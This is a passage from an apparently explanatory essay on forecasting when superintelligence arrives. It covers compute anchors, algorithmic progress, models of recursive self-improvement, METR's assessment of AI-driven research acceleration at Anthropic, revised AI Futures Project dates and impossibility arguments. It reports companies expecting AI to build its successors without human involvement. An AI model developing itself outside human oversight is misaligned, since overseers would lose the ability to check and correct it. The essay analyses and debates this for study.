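- 10³⁶ FLOP would take about a month's output from a one-gigawatt power station.
- 10⁴¹ FLOP would take between two and three years of the world's electricity.

Landauer's limit is therefore too remote to delay any early date. It is an obstacle to simply repeating evolution's 10⁴¹ operations, unless engineers learn to compute without erasing information, which Landauer's principle allows. Carlsmith used the same limit to bound how much the brain can compute. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so at body temperature it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. This is part of why he thought it unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

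### Who finds the program?

The most common objection to all these forecasts is that a fast enough computer is useless without the right program, and nobody can predict from hardware prices when someone will discover it. Moravec heard this view early from his adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing computers were already sufficient. He thought the field lacked theory, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", and on that view faster chips would not bring the date closer.

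Moravec replied that a lack of computing power had held the programs back. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed at about a million instructions a second, because budgets shrank and more groups shared the money. When the machines improved, programs began to solve old problems. In the late 1980s, programmers built text-reading programs with hand-made detectors for parts of letters. With ten times the computing power, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

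Training makes this reply much stronger because, as Carlsmith points out, it turns computation and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to write. A larger computing budget also lets researchers try more designs and test which old ones work at scale. Epoch AI notes that many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers could run them on enough hardware. Progress since 2020 fits this account better than McCarthy's, because much of it has come from building larger data centres.

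But a search also needs an environment and a way to score the results. A language model learns from text that people have already written, whereas repeating evolution would mean simulating a world for the creatures to live in. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that this would take far more computing than storing text or running a simple video game. Cotra's highest anchor counts only the computing done by the creatures' brains, so it isn't a safe upper limit, even for someone who accepts that blind search would eventually succeed.

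Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, also made this objection. *Bio Anchors*, an unofficial guide to the debate, paraphrases him as saying that Moravec went wrong by ignoring training. Yudkowsky didn't trust Cotra's anchors either, but he expected AI sooner than she did because he thought someone would find a new approach that needed much less computing. Not knowing what program AI will need is therefore a reason to widen the range of dates rather than move it later. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that he mostly attacked assumptions Cotra's report explicitly does not make.

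Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy at the time, gave the more useful defence of the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He defended it as a way to judge which dates would be surprisingly early or late, given what computing will cost. Such bounds are a more modest claim than a median of 2052, and most doubts about individual anchors don't undermine them. They are still only as reliable as the assumed growth rates.

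### How Cotra's date moved

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra called her estimates "very much in flux". Two years later she had moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040.

The growth rates turned out to be the main problem with Cotra's model. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters using her approach had expected effective computing, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold. Their estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but they greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. In 2025, John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model and got a date of about 2030. Cotra's original model had given less than a 10 per cent chance of a date that early.

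The anchors made surprisingly little difference. According to the same post, the very high and very low ones cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the model's result. The result depended more on a number that Cotra said she had researched least, though critics had spent much of their effort on the nematodes.

Others who worked with the model also moved to earlier dates. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* adjusted it to give earlier dates, and a December 2023 update added that even its aggressive version now looked too slow and gave a median of 2030 or earlier. Sarma and colleagues found in 2026 that the central estimates of models built on computing trends had moved to the 2030s.

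In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra published forecasts for the end of that year. She gave a 5 per cent chance that an AI would by then outperform the world's leading expert in every field, at similar cost and speed, and a 10 per cent chance that AI research would be almost completely automated, which she saw as the main route to such a system. She did not give a new median year. A few weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

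## How do assumptions about software and self-improvement move the date?

Forecasters who used Ajeya Cotra's method predicted dates for AI that were too late, mainly because algorithms improved faster than they had assumed. So two people who agree on every hardware figure can still give dates decades apart if they disagree about how fast algorithms improve, whether today's methods can reach human level, or whether AI will speed up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating.

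### What better algorithms save

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computing. The savings can come from the design of the network, the choice of data or the way training rewards good answers. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold saving each year. The figures for Cotra's model give a similar result. Effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year while training computing grew 3.6-fold, which leaves about threefold for algorithms.

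The table shows how much this moves the date for someone who thinks a mind would need 10³⁶ FLOP with today's algorithms. In every row, the largest training run so far is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the budget stays fixed, and chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year.

| Yearly saving from algorithms | Growth of effective computing | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4-fold | 64 years | 2090 |
| 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 29 years | 2055 |
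| 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 15 years | 2041 |

The last row assumes that savings measured on text prediction carry over to a machine nobody has built, and that algorithms keep improving at the same pace when budgets stop growing. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) points out that some improvements may appear only at larger scales of training. If many do, a freeze on spending would slow progress in algorithms as well as hardware.

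### When a feedback loop accelerates

Whether machines that design better machines would set off Good's intelligence explosion depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Let *S* stand for the quality of AI software and *E* for research effort. A simple model is

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *E* × *S*^(−β),

where *c* is a constant and β measures how much harder each improvement is than the last. As long as people do all the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies hire researchers and buy chips for experiments. Once AI does the research, better software means more research effort. If *E* grows as *S*^α, then

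growth rate of *S* = *c* × *S*^(α−β).

Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(β−α) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if α is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. The table shows ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, on fixed hardware, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

| Case | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
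| α is 0.5 above β | 0.71 times as long | 8 days | 20 months |
| α equals β | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| α is 0.5 below β | 1.41 times as long | 11 years | 37 years |

These three forecasters could agree about everything except one exponent. The acceleration in the first row can't continue for ever, because it implies infinitely many doublings in under 21 months. The dispute is over whether it stops before or after superintelligence. Software still improves in the last row, and new chips and staff would add effort that the table leaves out, so that row isn't a forecast of stagnation.

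### Reasons to expect a brake

Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued for a large β before modern language models existed. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), a reply to Kurzweil, they argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make the next advance. They called this the complexity brake. They thought human-level software would first require a detailed scientific understanding of human thought, and they expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

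That requirement now looks mistaken, since engineers trained today's models without any such understanding. But the brake doesn't depend on it, because machine learning could also reach a point where each advance takes far more work than the last.

The philosopher David Thorstad made the economic version of the argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). His main evidence includes the semiconductor industry, which needs about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density at the old pace. He also notes that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in skills such as chess.

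Chip research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while density doubled about 21 times. That puts β at roughly 0.2, so each doubling of density made the next about 15 per cent harder. Returns clearly diminished, but a loop with this β would still accelerate if each doubling of software supplied more than 15 per cent extra research effort. β could be much higher for AI software. If research effort, including computing for experiments, had to grow 2.5-fold a year to triple the efficiency of algorithms each year, β would be about 0.8. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but this doesn't show that the loop would slow down unless α is also small.

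α might be small because researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and more thinking by AI doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a month to run. The work that AI leaves to people also limits the overall speed-up. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly, the remaining tenth would cap the speed-up at tenfold. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, draw the opposite lesson from the same arithmetic, because each further step that a company automates brings a larger gain than the last. Automating 95 per cent of the work instead of 90 would raise the cap from tenfold to twentyfold. They report that frontier companies expect AI to develop its successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028.

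Economists can estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop from data on research inputs and outputs. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper's model of the loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note on the site of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. In that model, whether acceleration sustains itself depends on the strength of the feedback, so AI can speed up research a great deal without setting off an explosion.

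In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently and eventually makes discoveries. They agreed that recursive self-improvement was possible but disagreed about when it would come. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies.

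The split could reflect what company researchers see at work, what they hope for, or both. The sample can't show which, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those 25 came through referrals and professional contacts. Their answers help show where the reasoning diverges, but provide little evidence of how many researchers hold each view.

### Can language models get there?

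Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the industry is improving the wrong kind of system. He argues that a model trained mainly to predict text doesn't learn how the physical world works and can't plan by imagining the results of its actions. On this view, better language models won't bring human-level AI any closer, and when it arrives depends on when someone finds a different design.

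LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate. If a model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each step, its chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks rapidly as the task gets longer.

METR gives skilled people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original study combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a second to research problems that take an expert a full day's work. Combining them put models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a single scale.

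The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. If the chance of failure were the same in every minute of work, the 50 per cent horizon would be about three times the 80 per cent one, or 84 minutes. It was nearly eleven times as long, so the model failed less often on long tasks than its record on short ones would predict. It may notice and repair mistakes, or it may fail at certain kinds of task whatever their length. The figures also give sceptics some support, because the model is still unreliable on tasks of about half an hour, failing roughly one in five.

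Forecasters who expect early dates rely more on the trend. METR first found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January, METR (2026) remeasured it with more tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached a horizon of at least 16 hours. A horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is seven doublings further. It would arrive in early 2028 if each doubling takes 89 days, or in mid-2030 if each takes seven months.

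METR can't tell which path AI is now on, because it has too few tasks longer than 16 hours to measure reliably above that length. A year-long horizon wouldn't amount to AGI, because, as Second Thoughts stresses, the study covers only a particular kind of task and its results are weak evidence about most jobs.

The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts already mislead. He compares them with newer data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Real research tasks were far messier than the benchmark's, and AI could handle only much shorter ones than the benchmark suggests. The length of task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time at OpenAI also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied, so the gap was widening. Naam praises the forecasters and blames the error on a lack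 of real-world data. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can grade, which favours tidy problems.

Naam's analysis is the best evidence for later dates because it concerns the kind of work AI would have to take over to improve itself. However, it covers only a few months and uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable figures. Even if LeCun is right about the limits of language models, they could help researchers find the design that replaces them, so those limits might not delay human-level AI for long.

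### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, looking for the feedback loop in the company's own data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on staff numbers and the computing used for training, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

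METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language summary, adds that METR considered the estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. If the new pace held constant, progress that would have taken four years at the old pace would take about 37 months at 1.3 times the speed and 16 months at 3 times.

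The main published evidence is a capability index that puts many benchmark scores on one scale. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the finding that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

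METR gave several reasons for that guess. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, new data, extra staff or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it lasted. The speed-up also began around the time Claude became able to program on its own for hours. Staff said AI had helped them a great deal, mostly as an assistant rather than by doing research independently.

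Readers can't check the most important step because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and also had an interest in looking fast.

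Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known site, reports two findings that make the estimate look less solid. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from every developer gave a speed-up of only 1.4 times. METR suggested that earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or that the company may have tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals did, which could explain the lower figure.

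The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4 times, using a different argument. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, the rest of the line is less steep. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR didn't base its conclusion mainly on the index, which was just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to challenge the result with public data but ended up convinced by it.

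Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* says that David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves, were sceptical of the study. The objections included that it lacked empirical rigour, partly because of redactions, and that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

Progress may also have sped up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which curves best predicted capability data they had not been fitted to. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which it attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. It reported this in April, before METR's study began. METR also acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast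 by comparison.

The published evidence strongly supports the claim that Anthropic sped up, but support for a factor of two is weaker. It includes almost nothing outsiders can check about how much of the speedup came from AI. Shlegeris's reply is fair to METR, but readers have to trust a judgement based on evidence they can't see.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI makes progress about twice as fast as before. In August, the company said it had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in its latest filing for a share sale that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expected of its next models.

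### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Doubling the overall pace requires much more than doubling researchers' output, as Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

1. Progress comes from both training computing and algorithms. If computing grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. She used 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
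2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary increase is perhaps tenfold.

Cotra compares a tenfold increase to letting every researcher live through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. This differs from hiring ten times as many people, who would get in one another's way.

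Her result depends heavily on the first figure, the speedup in overall progress. Suppose training computing grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold. If overall progress runs at only 1.4 times the old pace, as on Ord's reading, the first two steps imply that algorithms are improving 1.9 times as fast, with about 3.5 times the labour. If it runs at twice the old pace, they imply 3.2 times as fast, with about ten times the labour. The same benchmark scores can therefore lead to very different estimates of how much AI has added to research labour.

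Other evidence on labour varies just as widely. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that they worked three times as fast, but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

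Experiments should be better evidence than opinions, but METR (2026) reported in February that its trial of AI coding tools had become unreliable because more and more developers refused to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so leaving them out makes the measured benefit too small.

Earlier in the year, many specialists had expected much less. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a real fourfold gain would be a reason to expect advanced AI much sooner, but that Anthropic was very unlikely to have achieved one. Ryan Greenblatt had expected an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but after METR's study he saw a big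 shift towards superintelligence arriving within one to two years. Shlegeris put the chance that companies build it within a year at about one in three.

Cotra writes in a subtitle that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That would require the self-improvement loop to keep accelerating, which goes beyond what METR measured. Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate its own research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow.

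He considers each link in the loop in turn. A modest rise in capability recently produced a large rise in research labour, so that link is stronger than he had thought. The extra labour has also roughly doubled the pace of progress without causing a shortage of computing for experiments, which counts against the strictest views about bottlenecks. A shortage could still come later, which he had always found the more plausible danger. Some recent progress came from improvements that were unusually easy to find, so research effort may produce more progress than he had assumed.

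In the simple equation, his first two points concern α and the third concerns β. His caution seems right. As AI takes over more of the research, progress speeds up even if α is smaller than β. What happens depends on how α and β compare only once AI does all the research and there are no tasks left to hand over. A doubling on the way to full automation is therefore good evidence that automation is near, but weaker evidence about what comes after it.

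### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has turned these assumptions into dates more often than anyone else. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario that reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode), which is earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. In December 2025 one run of a new model gave 2034 for superintelligence, which many readers took as a retreat.

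The group's forecasts then moved earlier during 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* when the automated coder would arrive. This is an AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
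| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three share a model and still differ by four decades at the late end, but by only five months at the early end.

They based these dates on time horizons, company revenue and their favourite measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. Time horizons had proved a poor guide because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

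months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months. Reaching 20 would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, as the group calculated from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date moves to November 2027. If the present uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as about the lowest possible figure, the date moves to spring 2030. Neither change moves this method's date beyond the next few years.

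After METR's study appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027. A SAR is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median for a SAR had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given even odds of one before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, would arrive before 2028. Both new forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

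They took METR's figures to mean that AI itself had made progress 1.7 times as fast. This fits the arithmetic, since 80 per cent of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7. They then used several methods to estimate when the SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of "research taste", skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
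| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up gained with each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's August model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

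The last method draws thousands of sets of possible values for the model's uncertain quantities, projects each set forward and discards those whose projections don't match METR's figures. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast date moved later, because the runs that met this requirement showed slower growth than most of the runs that matched the November figure alone.

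Six methods nearly all point to 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them use Anthropic's own data or METR's estimate based on it. An error in that data would shift several dates together. The straight-line and exponential methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates might be too late. The authors wrote quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

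In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Suppose someone accepted a figure of 4 per cent and thought METR would report such a speed-up 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 15 per cent of the time if it were not. After such a report, they should put the chance that the speed-up is real at 0.032 ÷ (0.032 + 0.144), or about 18 per cent. To move to "likely" in 2027, the group had to trust METR much more than that or trust its own model much less.

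The authors looked for what was wrong with their model but reached no firm conclusion. They still used it for the filtered forecast, so the February 2027 date comes from the few runs that happened to match a result that was very unlikely under the model. The simpler extrapolations deserve more weight here, even though they leave more out.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 per cent. He said it would surprise him, but not shock him, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed AI down.

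## Why do some experts say superintelligence will never come?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) repeat their claim that a machine with a person's general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Few researchers say it is impossible. About 4 per cent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents answered "never" when asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of existing, and just under 4 per cent in the Cybernews poll thought nobody could build AGI. But if any impossibility argument is sound, every date forecast for superintelligence is wrong, however few researchers accept the argument.

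Steven Pinker saw no reason to believe in a coming singularity, and Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, objected to extending growth curves indefinitely. But neither of these well-known sceptics argued that superintelligence is impossible.

### Three steps to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the case for superintelligence as a chain of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails. His paper *The Singularity* (2010) shares its title with the magazine issue of 2008. In simplified form, its premises are:

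1. There will be human-level AI, at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, there will soon be superintelligence, as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

By "soon" he meant within decades, and he allowed centuries for the first step. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he put the chance of it by 2100 somewhere above one half. Each step also assumes that no "defeater", such as a war or a ban, stops people or machines from using their abilities.

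He gave two arguments for the first step. The brain is a machine, meaning that its parts interact according to laws, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have it, should manage it much faster. For the second step, he argued that people can usually improve a method of making software. Emulation is an exception, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent.

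The third step is Good's argument, which depends on each gain in intelligence bringing a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. The accelerating growth that Thorstad disputes is part of this step. If a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence levels off only about 21 per cent above where it began.

| Ground for "never" | Step denied | What could still happen |
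|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem | 1, for computers | Human-level machines that use physics no computer can imitate |
| Skill and embodiment | 1, for machines without bodies and social lives | Robots that learn among people |
| Complex systems | 1 | Useful tools for limited purposes |
| Intractable learning | 1, for machines trained on human behaviour | Capable machines that don't resemble people |
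| No single scale of intelligence | 2 and 3 | Machines that beat people at one skill after another |
| Diminishing returns | 3 | AI somewhat more intelligent than people |
| The Chinese room | None, if only performance counts | Superintelligent behaviour without understanding |
| Choice or catastrophe | None | Superintelligence stays possible, but nobody builds it |

A journal published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. In his 2012 reply, also titled *The Singularity*, he counted about four authors who wholeheartedly expected a singularity and about seven who wholeheartedly rejected it. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail.

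### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no computer can match a human mind. His argument relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system F strong enough for arithmetic fails to prove some true statement. He constructed a sentence, G(F), that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. Lucas argued that people can see that G(F) is true, so their minds can do something no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books of 1989 and 1994. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes objections to it, including that human minds may be inconsistent, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them.

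Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, gave a reply that works even if human reasoning is consistent. The formal system F can prove that if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence G(F) is true, but it can't prove that F is consistent. To do better, a person would have to see that F is consistent, and if F describes a whole brain, it is far too complicated for anyone to check.

Penrose had a second argument that avoids this difficulty, because nobody has to inspect F.

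1. Suppose F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. She trusts her reasoning, so on this supposition F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The larger system F′, which adds the statement "I am F", must be sound too.
3. She concludes that G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But she has just derived G(F′) from the statement "I am F" and her own reasoning, and F′ contains nothing else. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture her reasoning.

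Chalmers thought this much stronger than Lucas's version, but he traced the contradiction to her certainty that her own beliefs are consistent. That certainty leads to a contradiction when she considers a sentence S that is true exactly when she doesn't believe it. If she believed S, her beliefs would be inconsistent. She is certain that they are consistent, so she concludes that she doesn't believe S. It follows that S is true, so she comes to believe it, which contradicts her conclusion. This reasoning doesn't assume that she is a computer. Chalmers concluded that people may be sound reasoners but can't be certain of it.

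Penrose (1996) replied that his mathematician needs to trust herself only about statements that a particular computation never stops. S isn't a statement of that kind, so the contradiction disappears. This is a good answer to Chalmers's objection, but it still requires a mathematician who is infallible about such statements and knows she is. Penrose had an idealised mathematician in mind, but to reach human level a machine only has to match real mathematicians, who make mistakes.

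Gödel drew a weaker conclusion, that either no machine can match the mind or some mathematical questions are beyond any proof. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) built a formal system to examine Penrose's second argument and proved Gödel's either-or statement within it, but that statement alone doesn't establish which half is true.

Superintelligence could still come even if Penrose is right that the brain relies on quantum processes no computer can imitate. Those processes are physical, so, as Chalmers points out, engineers might build machines that use them too. None of the premises in Chalmers's argument for superintelligence requires an AI to be an ordinary computer.

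Progress in machine mathematics can't refute Penrose's formal argument, because he never denied that a computer could prove a particular theorem. But it does make his idea of "understanding" less useful as a guide to what machines will achieve. ejhong's blog post *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"* lists things Penrose could still say machines lack, including sudden insight, a sense of which problems matter, and conscious experience. A machine that finds important proofs by some other route doesn't need sudden insight or conscious experience. Penrose hasn't given up his position. In a 2024 talk, posted in November 2026 as FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he explained why he believes consciousness goes beyond computable physics.

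### Skill and the body

Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that experts don't follow rules. A good driver sees what to do without consulting a list of facts, and Dreyfus thought that skill depends on having a body, needs and a life among other people. He was criticizing the AI of the time, in which programmers tried to write knowledge down as symbols and rules.

Dreyfus was largely right about that kind of program. But Chalmers notes that Dreyfus allowed that the brain might still be a machine that works through something like a neural network, and engineers have since built AI that way. In 1988, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought neural networks also had a very long way to go, because a network would need something like human needs and a human body to generalise as people do. Language models have neither, yet by 2026 the best could complete software tasks that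 take skilled people many hours. That is strong evidence that much intellectual skill doesn't require a body. It is weaker evidence about physical work such as nursing or plumbing, but superintelligence is usually defined to cover only intellectual fields.

Chalmers answers that if bodies and culture turn out to be essential, engineers can put the AI in a robot and let it live among other intelligent beings. Superintelligence would then take longer to build, because a robot can't gather experience as fast as a program can read.

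Two recent versions of the argument concern the brain. Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer*, argues that the brain's signals are too chemical, too slow and too bound up with the body to reduce to yes-or-no logic. Yet computers already use binary digits to represent chemical concentrations and other continuous quantities, with more digits where engineers want more precision. Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, doubts that such approximations are good enough, because in a chaotic system a tiny rounding error soon grows into a large one. But a slightly warmer brain would also follow a different course and still be intelligent. An emulation only needs to keep behaving as a working brain could, not to predict what one brain will do next. Highfield's point would matter more if rounding errors changed the general character of the behaviour as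 well as its details.

### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith published their impossibility claim in a 2022 book, with a second edition in 2025. They don't think that minds contain anything beyond physics. They argue that computers can run only algorithms, and that algorithms implement mathematical models. In their view, human intelligence comes from a living body in a changing environment, which is a complex system whose parts depend on one another and whose range of possible states is never fixed. Mathematics can model such a system only partly and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no program can reproduce what the system does.

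Landgrebe and Smith's formal argument rests on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average across many histories. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. The average across all gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round, but a typical gambler loses about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with $100, after 100 rounds the average is about $13,000, but the typical gambler has about 50 cents. Landgrebe and Smith think human life is much less regular than this game. They conclude that a machine's training examples never represent the situations it will meet later, so good results in training don't guarantee good results afterwards.

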